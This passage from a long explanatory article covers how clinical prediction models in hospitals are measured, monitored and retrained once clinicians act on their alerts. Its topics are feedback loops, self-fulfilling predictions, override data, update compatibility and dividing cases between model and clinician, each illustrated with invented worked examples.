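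A hospital could hardly run this test with deterioration alerts, because randomly withholding them might reassure staff about a patient in danger. The formula still shows that an effect too small for a single hospital to detect can distort a tool's measured accuracy.

### Reconstructing outcomes without the tool

Several simpler remedies have problems. Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would give data unaffected by the alerts but may put those patients at risk. Tracking patients' outcomes instead of accuracy leaves the cause of a disappointing result unclear, since staff may be ignoring the alert or the treatment may not work. Ansari and colleagues also warn against simply adding treatment to the model's inputs. Sicker patients tend to get more treatment, so the model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk.

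Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes would have occurred without the tool, then recompute its accuracy against that number. The estimate starts from the treatment's average causal effect on the patients who received it, before and after the tool arrived:

tool's effect on the event rate = (treatment effect after × share of patients treated after) − (treatment effect before × share treated before)

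In the running example, suppose that nobody received the treatment before the hospital installed the alert, and that staff now treat 80% of false alerts as well as true ones. They treat 108 patients and prevent 16 deteriorations, an average effect of −14.8 percentage points. Multiplying by the 10.8% of patients who received treatment gives a tool effect of −1.6 points. The observed event rate is 3.4%, so the rate without the tool would have been 5%. The corrected measures follow:

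PPV = observed PPV − tool's effect ÷ share of patients with an alert = 0.178 + 0.016 ÷ 0.135 = 30%

sensitivity = 1 − rate of events without an alert ÷ event rate without the tool = 1 − 0.010 ÷ 0.050 = 80%

specificity = share of patients with no alert and no event ÷ (1 − event rate without the tool) = 0.855 ÷ 0.950 = 90%

The method assumes that the tool changes care only for patients with alerts, so the negative predictive value (the share of patients without an alert who stay stable) needs no correction. Repeating the calculation at every threshold gives a corrected AUROC.

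The result is only as good as the estimated treatment effect. If clinicians choose the patients who look sickest, treatment will seem less effective than it is unless the analysis accounts for what they saw. When this error is the same before and after deployment, the size of the resulting error in the PPV is

error in the treatment effect × additional patients treated ÷ patients with an alert

Underestimating the benefit by 5 points in the example would make the corrected PPV 4 points too low, at 26%. The error almost disappears if the treatment is a scarce resource such as an intensive care bed, because when every bed is full, the tool can change who gets one but not how many patients do.

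Ansari and colleagues tested the correction on a million simulated patients under 100 simulated clinicians. When the tool raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the observed PPV by about 65%. The corrected values stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios, including one in which a new laboratory test or some other influence also increased treatment.

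These results are encouraging, but the simulation made the problem easier because its clinicians decided whom to treat without considering the risk factors that only they could see. Real clinicians do act on such private information, which makes their control valuable but also makes the tool's accuracy harder to recover. For example, if the data didn't include the dialysis catheter that Adam Hart noticed, the estimated effect of giving fluids could be wrong.

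The method also assumes that the tool affects care only through its alerts, and automation bias can violate that assumption. Suppose the absence of an alert reassures nurses, and 5 patients they would otherwise have rescued now deteriorate. Even with a perfect estimate of the tool's overall effect, the formulas would give a sensitivity of 70% and a PPV of 26%, because they would count the effects of the nurses' reduced vigilance as model errors. The correction still worked in two simulated scenarios in which some patients lost treatment after the tool was introduced, so it may tolerate a small effect of this kind.

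Finally, the correction covers only yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it does not apply to continually updated scores such as eCARTv5.

### Watching for a decline with CUSUM charts

A hospital that only wants to know whether its tool has deteriorated can use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a method from industrial quality control. The chart adds up small departures from a required standard until they are too large to attribute to chance. If the hospital requires a PPV of at least 28%, each false alert adds 0.28 to the total and each true alert subtracts 0.72. At the alert's true PPV of 30%, the total tends to fall. If the PPV drops to 20%, the total rises by 0.08 per alert on average. The chart signals a problem when the sum since any earlier point exceeds a set limit.

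In the running example, the PPV appears to be 18% on the recorded outcomes, so the sum would climb by about 0.10 per alert from the first day even though nothing is wrong with the model. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* by following only patients who received standard care, because the extra treatment could not have changed their outcomes. If staff treat 80% of alerts regardless of which are true, 27 alerts remain untreated and 8 of them are true, which gives the correct PPV of 30%. Sensitivity among untreated patients would be wrong, at 8 of 18, or 44%, because treatment has removed most of the flagged patients from the count. Feng and colleagues therefore monitor conditional measures such as predictive values and calibration.

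The PPV measured in untreated patients falls when nurses are good at choosing which alerts to override. With 95 false alerts and 40 true ones, the actual PPV is about 30%. If nurses leave half of the false alerts untreated but only a tenth of the true ones, the untreated group contains 47.5 false alerts and 4 true ones, and the PPV appears to be about 8%. The chart can still work if this distortion stays constant, because it looks for a change from the starting level. It can mislead if nurses become better or worse at choosing whom to treat.

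Feng and colleagues simulated three levels of trust. In the first, treatment was unrelated to the prediction. In the second, the chance of treatment equalled the predicted risk. In the third, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. Greater trust substantially delayed detection of the model's decline when errors grew mainly among high-risk patients, because few of those patients remained untreated. When errors grew at both ends of the risk scale, trust made little difference. Ansari and colleagues describe the method as less effective when trust is high, but that is true only when errors grow mainly among high-risk patients. This kind of decline is more worrying for a deterioration alert, whose purpose is to find those patients.

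Clinicians' scepticism can also make a model's decline harder to detect on the monitoring chart. In another simulation, clinicians began to rely more on a risk factor missing from the data just as the model deteriorated, and the chance of detecting the decline fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider this timing unlikely in practice. In the heart-sound experiment, few participants noticed that the AI was failing, which suggests that clinicians would usually react later.

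A later paper, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy et al., 2023), compared several CUSUM charts for a readmission model with a naive one that ignored the effect of treatment. The naive chart was the fastest to signal a decline that affected all patients, but partly because it was responding to a drop in positive predictive value that had already occurred when the model went into use. In other settings it was among the slowest.

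Their charts for average PPV use a different correction, which weights each patient by the inverse of their chance of receiving the treatment they got. This works only if every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment, a condition called positivity. The more accurate the model, the more likely this condition is to fail. If clinicians arrange follow-up for every patient whom a trusted model rates as high-risk, the hospital has no record of how such patients fare without it. Randomising follow-up guarantees positivity, but in the simulations it sped up detection only when the decline involved patients who received follow-up, which clinicians choose less often in ordinary practice.

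The most powerful of the corrected charts checked for subgroups in which the predicted risks were too extreme. It controls false alarms without requiring positivity, but its signals are harder to interpret because the problem may affect only a small subgroup or may have existed from the start. As Ansari and colleagues point out, all of these charts can signal that performance has changed, but they don't estimate by how much.

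### Predictions that cause their own outcome

Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to notice because they raise the model's measured accuracy. Suppose a mortality model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would die despite full treatment. Doctors withdraw life support from 50 of the 100, chosen without regard to who would survive, and all 50 die. Of these, 30 would have died anyway and 20 would have lived. Deaths among the flagged patients rise from 60 to 80, so the model's positive predictive value (PPV) rises from 60% to 80%.

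In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out when a model can do harm without its AUROC falling. They consider a yes-or-no outcome, a yes-or-no treatment and a single yes-or-no patient feature, such as whether a tumour grows fast. The model predicts the chance of the outcome from that feature, and the hospital treats patients whose predicted chance exceeds a threshold. They call a model with its threshold self-fulfilling if its AUROC after deployment is at least as high as before, and harmful if at least one group of patients has worse outcomes than under the earlier practice.

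Their theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Before deployment, the hospital treated either everyone or no one.
- After deployment, it treats one group and not the other.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

Under these assumptions, some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling. The AUROC cannot fall if treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome in either group, but it must fall if treatment lowers that chance in both groups and neither outcome is certain in either group. This is because only one group's treatment changes, so only that group's outcome rate can change, and the AUROC rises if that rate moves further from the other group's.

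Whether patients are harmed depends on how the treatment affects those whose care changes. The model's accuracy on past patients doesn't measure that effect, so a high AUROC in a validation study doesn't guarantee that using the model will help.

In one example, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It decides to treat only those who a model predicts will survive for six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter survival, so they lose the treatment, even though fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

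Some invented numbers show what happens. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing | 60 | 60 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

In this example, the model's AUROC rises even though twenty more patients die within six months. With a single yes-or-no feature, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Van Amsterdam and colleagues ran numerical experiments to see whether such cases require unusual treatments. Without assuming extreme treatment effects, they found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1, even when they kept only treatments that were beneficial on average.

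A change in AUROC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on what the model predicts and what the hospital did before.

| New rule | Earlier practice | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients likely to have a good outcome | No one treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients likely to have a bad outcome | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
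| Treat patients likely to have a bad outcome | No one treated | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row of the table. The deterioration alert belongs in the bottom row if no one received the treatment before. As a yes-or-no output, the alert has an AUROC of 0.85 if nobody acts on it and 0.80 after clinicians save 16 patients. The table correctly lists this fall as a benefit. A hospital that withdrew the alert because of the lower score would give up those 16 rescues.

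Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to determine after the fact whether a model did harm, but do not recommend it for evaluating new models. They prefer that developers predict each patient's outcome under a specified treatment, or the difference that treatment would make. Predicting either one would have shown that radiotherapy helps patients with fast-growing tumours. Building such models requires data from large, detailed randomised trials, or observational data that record everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

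### What stable calibration implies

Checking calibration can reveal that survival among patients with fast-growing tumours has halved, which the AUROC cannot show. A model calibrated on the old data would predict 40% survival for these patients, but the hospital would now observe 20%.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their setting, the change in a group's outcome rate is

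change in the share treated × effect of treatment in that group

If the same model is calibrated both before and after deployment, the outcome rate in each group must be the same at both times, because the model's predictions have not changed. This means that in each group, the tool either left treatment unchanged or changed a treatment that had no effect on the outcome.

They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions, but their example suggests an exception. If the hospital had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 60 and 40 and the model would have remained calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them. Stable calibration in this setting means that using the tool did not change the predicted outcome, but other outcomes can matter too.

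The direction of a calibration error also shows here whether the new policy helped or harmed a group of patients. If fewer patients survive than predicted, the policy harmed them. If 18% deteriorate when the predicted risk was 30%, it helped them. In a real hospital, the same gaps could come from a new drug, a different mix of patients or a fault in the data.

### When clinicians override or past treatment varied

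The theorem excludes clinician control because it assumes that doctors follow the threshold exactly. It also assumes that past practice was uniform. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more varied practice to future work, but small examples can show where the result fails.

Some overrides only weaken the effect. Suppose that doctors override the radiotherapy rule and treat 25 of the 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, without knowing who will benefit. Then 25 patients survive instead of 20, and the AUROC rises to 0.68 instead of 0.71. If the doctors could recognise 15 of the 20 patients whose survival depends on radiotherapy, treating just those 15 would raise the number of survivors to 35, and the AUROC would be 0.63. Both AUROCs are still above the original 0.60, and both policies still cause extra deaths. The table is therefore correct in both cases, because the outcomes of patients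 with slow-growing tumours have not changed.

The table can be wrong when overrides change outcomes in both groups. In the deterioration example, suppose that nurses also spot all 10 patients whom the alert missed, and that treatment again works half of the time. They prevent 5 more deteriorations, for a total of 21. The observed sensitivity is now 24 of 29, or 83%, and the AUROC is 0.857, slightly higher than the original 0.850. Every change in treatment helped, but according to the table, this rise means that the tool did harm. The AUROC rose because the nurses prevented half of the deteriorations among patients without alerts but only 40% of those among patients with alerts.

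A similar problem arises when treatment varied among past patients. Suppose a hospital has two groups of 100 patients. Without treatment, 50 patients in one group and 20 in the other would survive. The hospital used to treat half of each group, chosen without regard to who would benefit, and now treats only the group with the better outlook.

| Additional survivors if all 100 are treated (better outlook / worse outlook) | Total survivors before | Total survivors after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
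|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 10 | 85 | 90 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 10 / 20 | 85 | 80 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The AUROC rises by about the same amount in both rows, but the new policy leads to five fewer deaths in one row and five more in the other. Under the theorem's assumptions, a model that harms one group also makes outcomes worse on average, because the other group's care stays the same. When one group gains treatment as the other loses it, harming one group does not necessarily worsen the average. A hospital would need to know how much each group benefits from treatment to tell the two rows apart.

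The calibration result holds under more of these complications. The same product gives the change in a group's outcomes even when clinicians treat only some of its patients, before or after deployment, as long as the patients they choose are typical of the group. Informed overrides can change outcomes without changing the treatment rate. Doctors might treat as many patients as before but choose them better, which would improve survival and disrupt the model's calibration. Calibration also averages over everyone with the same predicted risk. If an alert leads to five rescues and five harmful interventions among patients with the same score, the model can remain perfectly calibrated even though ten patients' outcomes have changed.

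## How model updates interact with clinicians' reliance

Hospitals and vendors retrain predictive models because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. They usually retrain on recent records. Once clinicians act on a model's predictions, those records include outcomes the model influenced, so retraining can make the model worse. Clinicians may also have spent months learning the old model's strengths and weaknesses, so an update can make their decisions worse even when the new model is better.

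Updating a model helps when its predictions haven't influenced the data. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* used past emergency-department records to simulate predicting admissions at triage, so the predictions could not have changed anyone's care. A model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 had a mean AUROC of 0.875 from 2018 to 2023, with most of its decline between 2020 and 2022. Retraining it every six months raised the mean to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better.

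### How a false alarm becomes a true label

The danger is easiest to see in a model that predicts death in intensive care. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, describe the loop as follows:

1. The model wrongly predicts that a patient will die.
2. The doctor believes the prediction and gives palliative care instead of treatment that would have worked.
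3. The patient dies, and the hospital records a death.
4. The next model trains on that record and becomes more likely to predict death for similar patients.

Wrong predictions of survival do not contribute to this feedback loop. The patient gets treatment and still dies, so the record correctly shows a death.

Suppose that an intensive care unit has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will die regardless of treatment and 900 will survive if treated. The model flags 80 of the 100 and 180 of the 900 as likely to die. Its false-positive rate, the share of survivors it flags (one minus specificity), is 20%. If doctors believe every flag and do not treat the flagged patients, the 180 die too, and the hospital records 280 deaths and 720 survivors. The model flagged none of those 720, so its recorded false-positive rate is zero. A hospital that had settled on a rate of 20% would then lower the threshold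 until the model flagged 144 of the 720. Among the next 900 patients who could survive, the model would flag 324, a true rate of 36%. Two more rounds would raise the true rate to 49% and then 59%.

The loop can occur without a change in treatment if the label is itself a clinician's decision. When a hospital trains a scan-reading model on radiologists' reports, every false finding that a radiologist accepts becomes a positive label. Radiologists using the pulmonary-embolism tool accepted more of its positive findings by the second year. If some of the extra acceptances were mistakes, a model retrained on those reports would learn them as correct.

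### The simulation on intensive-care records

Adam and colleagues simulated the loop with MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital. They predicted death from vital signs, laboratory results and other data on 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom died. For each batch of new patients, the simulation works like this:

1. The current model predicts who will die.
2. Whenever the model flags a survivor, the simulation changes the recorded outcome to death with probability γ, the trust parameter. At γ = 1, doctors believe every prediction.
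3. The model trains on the altered batch, in which all other outcomes are unchanged.
4. The simulation resets the threshold so that the false-positive rate on the original and altered records together returns to its target, usually 20%.

The researchers then measured the false-positive rate on separate patients whose outcomes they had not altered. With a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted risk factors, the false-positive rate kept rising over 50 updates while the AUROC stayed stable. As in the invented example, a lower threshold flags more survivors but doesn't change the ranking of patients, so the AUROC stays the same. Keeping the threshold fixed made the effect stronger.

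The damage sometimes shows in the AUROC, which fell in random forests, models that combine many decision trees. A forest retrained each year on true outcomes did best, one not updated since 1997 did worse, and one retrained on altered outcomes did worst. Whether a hospital should retrain a model therefore depends on how much the model has influenced the hospital's records.

The retraining method also affected how quickly the false-positive rate rose. The rate rose fastest when the logistic model took a single training step on the latest batch alone, and most slowly when every update also included the original, unaltered training data. Fully refitting the existing model to only the past year's records was among the worst methods. Nestor and colleagues had earlier recommended this method because it adapted fastest after the hospital changed its record system. It makes sense for clean data,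 but it discards the only outcomes that the model could not have affected.

### What scepticism can and cannot prevent

When Adam and colleagues lowered γ below 1, the false-positive rate rose more slowly. Varying the clinicians' own false-positive rate from 1% to 20% made little difference.

In the invented intensive care unit, scepticism does more than slow the damage. If doctors believe half of the false alarms, 90 of the 180 patients die and 90 survive as recorded false positives. The recorded rate is 90 of 810, or 11%, so the hospital lowers the threshold by less than before, and the true rate goes to 28% instead of 36%. If the ranking of patients never changes and the hospital always uses only the latest records, the true rate eventually settles at

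target rate ÷ (1 − γ × (1 − target rate))

If a model is tuned to a 20% false-positive rate on records that label believed false alarms as true cases, its actual false-positive rate will be higher. It is 33% when doctors believe half of the false alarms, 71% when they believe nine in ten, and 100% when they believe all of them. When doctors correctly override the model, they protect today's patients and also keep its mistakes out of its next training set.

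Clinicians may lose trust in a model as it gets worse. Adam and colleagues simulated this by setting γ, the clinicians' trust, to one minus the model's latest false-positive rate. They measured that rate on the original training data because the newer records were already altered. This adjustment slowed the damage for XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, but not for the random forest. The forest's threshold had to rise quickly to keep the false-positive rate at 20% on all the accumulated records. At the higher threshold, the forest flagged fewer of the original patients, so its measured false-positive rate fell and the simulated clinicians trusted it more, even as it did worse on new patients. Real clinicians who rely on a vendor's published error rate could make the same mistake if the vendor keeps testing on old patients.

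### Detecting and removing the altered outcomes

Adam and colleagues propose a statistical test for the feedback loop, which works by comparing the model's sensitivity before and after deployment. In the hypothetical unit, the model originally flagged 80% of the patients who died. After doctors acted on its false alarms, it had flagged 260 of 280 recorded deaths, or 93%. This rise in sensitivity is a warning sign of the loop, but a hospital could easily mistake it for an improvement in the model.

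The test works best when the model starts with plenty of clean data. With 1,000 training patients and an initial false-positive rate of 20%, the test detected the loop after 20 new patients, before the rate had risen. With 100 training patients, it needed 30 new patients, and by then the rate had reached 46%. The test also takes longer when false positives are rarer. With 1,000 training patients and an initial rate of 5%, it needed 440 new patients, although the rate had hardly changed by then.

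Once a hospital suspects a loop, it can leave some patients out of retraining. The researchers compared three ways of choosing them with an ideal that removed exactly the falsified outcomes:

- Dropping every new patient whom the model had flagged came closest to the ideal.
- Dropping recorded deaths at random, until their share matched the original data, did almost as well.
- Dropping the flagged patients about whom the model was least confident did worse than dropping deaths at random.

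The first method's success may be specific to these data, because it raised the AUROC even when there was no feedback loop. It also limits the training data. If the invented deterioration alert retrained only on patients without an alert, the new records would contain just 10 deteriorations among 865 patients, all of them missed by the old model. The random method needs a stable death rate, so a new disease or a change in admissions could make its results wrong.

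Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. It assumes that whenever a clinician believes a false alarm, the patient dies as a result. In a simpler artificial dataset, the model eventually recovered as correctly labelled cases accumulated.

### When a successful alert misleads its successor

Deterioration alerts have the opposite problem, because when staff respond to a correct alert and prevent the deterioration, the record makes the alert look like a false positive. A model retrained on the invented hospital's records after treatment would estimate flagged patients' risk at about 18%, above the hospital's 10% threshold, so the alert would still fire. If staff treated 90% of true alerts and treatment worked 80% of the time, only about 11 of the 135 flagged patients, or 8%, would deteriorate, and the retrained model would no longer flag these patients. Unless staff treated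 them anyway, 40 would deteriorate the following year, and retraining again would bring the alert back.

Ansari and colleagues warn in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that a hospital may start this process itself by updating a model whose performance only appears to have declined.

Vaid and colleagues simulated this kind of retraining in a 2023 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, using 130,000 critical-care admissions at two health systems. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. If the hypothetical deterioration alert's 90% specificity fell by the same proportions, its false alerts would rise from 95 to between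 about 170 and 430.

Using one model can also make another model less accurate. In the second part of the simulation, the hospital used a kidney-injury model, then trained a new mortality model on the resulting records. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that preventing one complication can also prevent a later death, which changes the relationship between a patient's early condition and survival. Since nobody knows all the relationships of this kind, a hospital can't easily tell which records are safe for training a model that seems unrelated.

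When the hospital ran both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. This can happen without retraining, because if a doctor acts on the kidney prediction, the mortality prediction made at the same moment describes a patient whose care has since changed. New measurements would allow a new prediction, but Mount Sinai notes that collecting them can be costly or impractical.

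HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) gives the study's main conclusion in its title. Vaid and colleagues recommend that developers simulate an updating strategy at each hospital before using it, and that hospitals record when a prediction influenced care. Most remedies depend on these records.

### Evidence from tools in use

This problem arose in Scotland with SPARRA, a score for a person's risk of emergency hospital admission within 12 months. Public Health Scotland calculates the score every month for almost the whole population, and GPs can see it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which was built from records for 2013 to 2018, when GPs could already act on version 3. Version 4's AUROC was 0.799, compared with 0.781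 for version 3.

Suppose that version 3 predicts a 40% risk for a group of patients, and their GPs respond with closer follow-up that halves the risk. Version 4, trained on the resulting data, would predict a 20% risk for such patients. If it replaced version 3, GPs might stop the follow-up, and the risk would return to 40%. Liley and colleagues propose showing GPs whichever of the two scores is higher. This keeps the old warning in place but slightly lowers AUROC and makes calibration somewhat worse, since always choosing the higher score tends to overstate risk.

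They also found that a model trained once, with a 2014 cut-off, showed no significant loss of accuracy through 2017, as long as it received each patient's latest data. Public Health Scotland ran version 3 for a decade without updating the model and intended to run version 4 the same way. For a tool this stable, frequent retraining would add a risk of feedback for little benefit.

How much predictions contaminate outcomes also depends on how often they change what clinicians do. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied this in Toronto after a model had gone into clinical use, in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. They surveyed clinicians about actions such as reviewing the chart, assessing the patient or starting treatment, and grouped the responses as "expected" (36), "agree" (30) and "disagree" (34). A prediction that the clinician already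 expected or disagrees with may not change the patient's care. If such predictions are as common elsewhere, simulations in which doctors believe every flag considerably overstate the contamination.

### Overrides as training data

A developer could train the model on records of clinicians' overrides as well as on patients' outcomes. But clinicians sometimes reject recommendations for reasons unrelated to whether they were correct. If nurses dismiss more deterioration alerts on understaffed nights, a model that treats every dismissal as a correction will learn to issue fewer alerts when the ward is busiest.

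*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to sort these reasons before learning from them. The researchers work at a company called Altitude and developed the method while running a chronic care tool. The table applies their five types of override to the deterioration alert.

| Type | Example | What the developer should update |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The nurse knows the patient has just walked back from the bathroom | The model's inputs, to include the missing fact |
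| Judgment | An experienced nurse sees the same data and disagrees | The recommendation itself |
| Workflow | The nurse agrees but has two other emergencies | Nothing; the case is left out of training |
| Protocol | A ward rule requires a different first step | The model's description of the setting |
| Capability | A new nurse is unsure how to carry out the recommendation | An estimate of the nurse's skill, so that the tool can offer help |

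A clinician who modifies a recommendation gives more information than one who accepts or rejects it. If a doctor halves a suggested dose, the developer learns that the drug was probably right and the dose too high. Acceptance can mean very little. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without examining them, and a simple system would count those acceptances as strong support.

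Their main concern is what they call suppression bias, in which a system stops making good recommendations because many clinicians lack the confidence to follow them. In their example, 35 of 50 primary care clinicians decline to start a heart-failure drug and refer the patient to a cardiologist instead. A system that counts each response equally concludes that the referral is better. They would therefore weight each response by

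β₀ + β₁ × capability

where capability runs from 0 to 1 and the two β values are positive constants. Suppose that the 35 have a capability of 0.2 and the other 15 have 0.9. If β₀ is 0.1 and β₁ is 1, the 15 who accept the drug have a total weight of 15, against 10.5 for the 35 who decline it. If β₀ is 0.5, the totals are 21 and 24.5, and the system still suppresses the drug. Treated as a weighted vote, the correction works here only if β₁ is more than about three times β₀.

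The capability estimate is the weakest part of the proposal. The system rates a clinician as more capable when its current model predicts her choices well, then gives her choices more weight when it updates the model. A nurse like Adam Hart, who notices a dialysis catheter that the software missed, would be harder to predict and could get a low rating because he acted on what he correctly noticed. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and would test the finished model against patients' outcomes, starting again if its preferred actions were associated with worse results. That test needs a causal analysis, because clinicians may override the system more often for sicker patients, who would have done worse anyway.

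Even outcome data may not reveal that a system has wrongly stopped making a recommendation. Once the tool stops suggesting a referral, clinicians can no longer accept or reject it, and the override rate looks reassuringly low. Singh and colleagues suggest periodically testing dropped recommendations on cases set aside for this. They also warn that experienced clinicians may share a bias, which giving their judgments extra weight would amplify.

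The proposal assumes that clinicians differ in skill, that the system can infer why each one disagreed, and that it can follow patients long enough to see the result. It also assumes that clinicians are paid for good outcomes, since a doctor who earns more from referrals may override the system for that reason. Singh and colleagues consider chronic care much better suited to the method than hospital alerts, where each decision is brief and seldom recurs in the same form. They have not yet reported a validation, so the method is plausible, but nobody has shown that it improves a tool.

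### When a more accurate update lowers joint accuracy

Even an update trained on perfect data can disrupt the way clinicians use a tool. Over time, a clinician may learn which cases a model handles well and check only the rest. If the new version makes mistakes on cases where she has learned to trust the model, she is unlikely to catch them.

Bansal and colleagues (2019) proposed a compatibility score for this risk:

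compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

A score of 100% means the update introduces no new errors. An invented example shows why accuracy alone is not enough. A model handles 80 routine and 20 difficult cases. The old version gets every routine case right but only 5 of the difficult ones, so the clinician accepts its routine answers and decides the difficult cases herself, getting 15 right. She keeps these habits after each of three possible updates.

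| Version | Routine cases right | Difficult cases right | Standalone accuracy | Compatibility | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 85% | – | 95% |
| Update A | 74 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 92% | 93% | 89% |
| Update B | 80 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Update C | 80 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 92% | 94% | 95% |

Update A is seven points more accurate overall than the old version and still gets right the five difficult cases that the old version did. But joint accuracy falls by six points because the clinician accepts all six of its new errors on routine cases. Update B is two points less accurate than A on its own but avoids the drop in joint accuracy.

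The compatibility score counts new errors even in cases where clinicians don't rely on the tool. Update C gets all five of those difficult cases wrong, so its score is almost as low as A's. But the clinician was deciding those cases herself, so the new errors do no harm. To predict an update's effect, a hospital needs to know where clinicians rely on the tool as well as where its answers have changed.

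Telling the clinician about update A would help only if she could adapt. If she began accepting every answer, joint accuracy would be 92%, still below the original 95%. To get from there to 95%, she would have to catch three of the six routine errors without making new ones.

The usual advice about maintenance does not suit both updates. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) argues that hospitals should repair failing models before users notice, because trust is hard to regain after a visible failure. Davis and colleagues expect that some updates could be almost invisible to users. That is sensible for update B, but a silent switch to update A would preserve the clinician's trust where it had become dangerous. They also say that clinicians need a better understanding of routine maintenance, which could include being told where a new version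 behaves differently.

### Compatibility for risk rankings

The score of Bansal and colleagues requires a yes-or-no answer, whereas many clinical models produce a risk that different users may act on at different thresholds. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, give an example in which both versions rank every patient perfectly, yet the score is 50%, 75% or 100% depending on the new version's threshold. They propose a measure based on pairs, each consisting of one patient with the outcome and one without:

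rank-based compatibility = pairs that both versions rank correctly ÷ pairs that the old version ranks correctly

In another of their examples, 11 patients form 30 such pairs. The old version ranks 26 correctly and the new one ranks 28 correctly, so the AUROC rises from 0.87 to 0.93. The new version gets one of the original 26 wrong, so rank-based compatibility is 25 of 26, or 96%. It correctly classifies 8 of the 9 patients whom the old version classified correctly, so the yes-or-no score is 89%.

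The two AUROCs set a minimum for the new measure, provided that the update ranks at least as well as the old version:

minimum compatibility = (old AUROC + new AUROC − 1) ÷ old AUROC

If an update raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85, compatibility (the share of patient pairs ranked correctly by the old version that the new version also ranks correctly) could be anywhere from 81% to 100%. At the lower end, out of every 100 pairs, the new version would correct the 20 that the old version misranked but misrank 15 that the old version ranked correctly, for a net gain of five.

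Ötles and colleagues therefore train the update to minimise a combination of two losses:

α × prediction error + (1 − α) × (1 − compatibility)

At α = 1 this is ordinary training, and lower values put more weight on agreement with the old version's correct rankings. (During training they replace the count of pairs with a smooth approximation, because a small adjustment to the model usually leaves the count unchanged and so gives the training method no direction to follow.)

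They tested the method on a model that predicts death in hospital from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. Compared with standard ways of choosing an update, it raised rank-based compatibility by 0.019 (confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035) and did not significantly lower the AUROC. The update kept about 19 more correct rankings for every 1,000 that the old version had right. Improving compatibility seems to reduce accuracy little in this case, although the gain is also small. The measure compares models and doesn't include clinicians' expectations, so the result can't show how many bedside decisions would improve.

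Both compatibility measures also require outcomes that the old model did not affect. In the invented intensive care unit where doctors believed every false alarm, the old model appears to be right about 980 of 1,000 patients, including the 180 who died because of its mistakes. An update that stopped flagging those 180 but otherwise gave the same answers would score only 82% on compatibility, while one that repeated all the fatal mistakes would score 100%. A hospital should therefore calculate compatibility on patients whose care the old model did not affect, such as those treated before it went into use.

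## Dividing cases between the model and the clinician

In most of the arrangements so far, a clinician could look at every recommendation, and joint accuracy depended on which ones she chose to override. A hospital can instead settle in advance who decides which cases, so that clinicians spend their time where they are likely to improve on the model. There are three common rules for dividing the work:

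- **Abstention:** the model answers only when its confidence is above a set level and passes every other case to a clinician.
- **Learning to defer:** developers train a system to estimate who will do better on each case, and it sends the clinician the cases where she has the advantage.
- **Risk-band automation:** the model alone decides every case within one range of predicted risk, usually the lowest, and clinicians decide the rest.

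Abstention does not take the clinician's strengths into account. Suppose that a tool is right about 80% of patients in each of two groups, while a clinician is right about 90% in one group and 70% in the other. An abstaining tool treats the groups alike because its confidence is the same in both. A tool that defers sends her only the group in which she is more accurate than it is. Risk-band automation is simpler to set up than deferral because it does not require estimating the clinician's accuracy on each case.

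### The learning-to-defer objective

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, give a general formula for the loss on a single case. If the clinician's answer is final whenever she receives the case, it becomes

loss = (1 − r) × L(m, y) + r × [L(h, y) + c]

where

- r is 0 if the model decides the case and 1 if the clinician does;
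- m is the model's answer, h is the clinician's answer and y is the truth;
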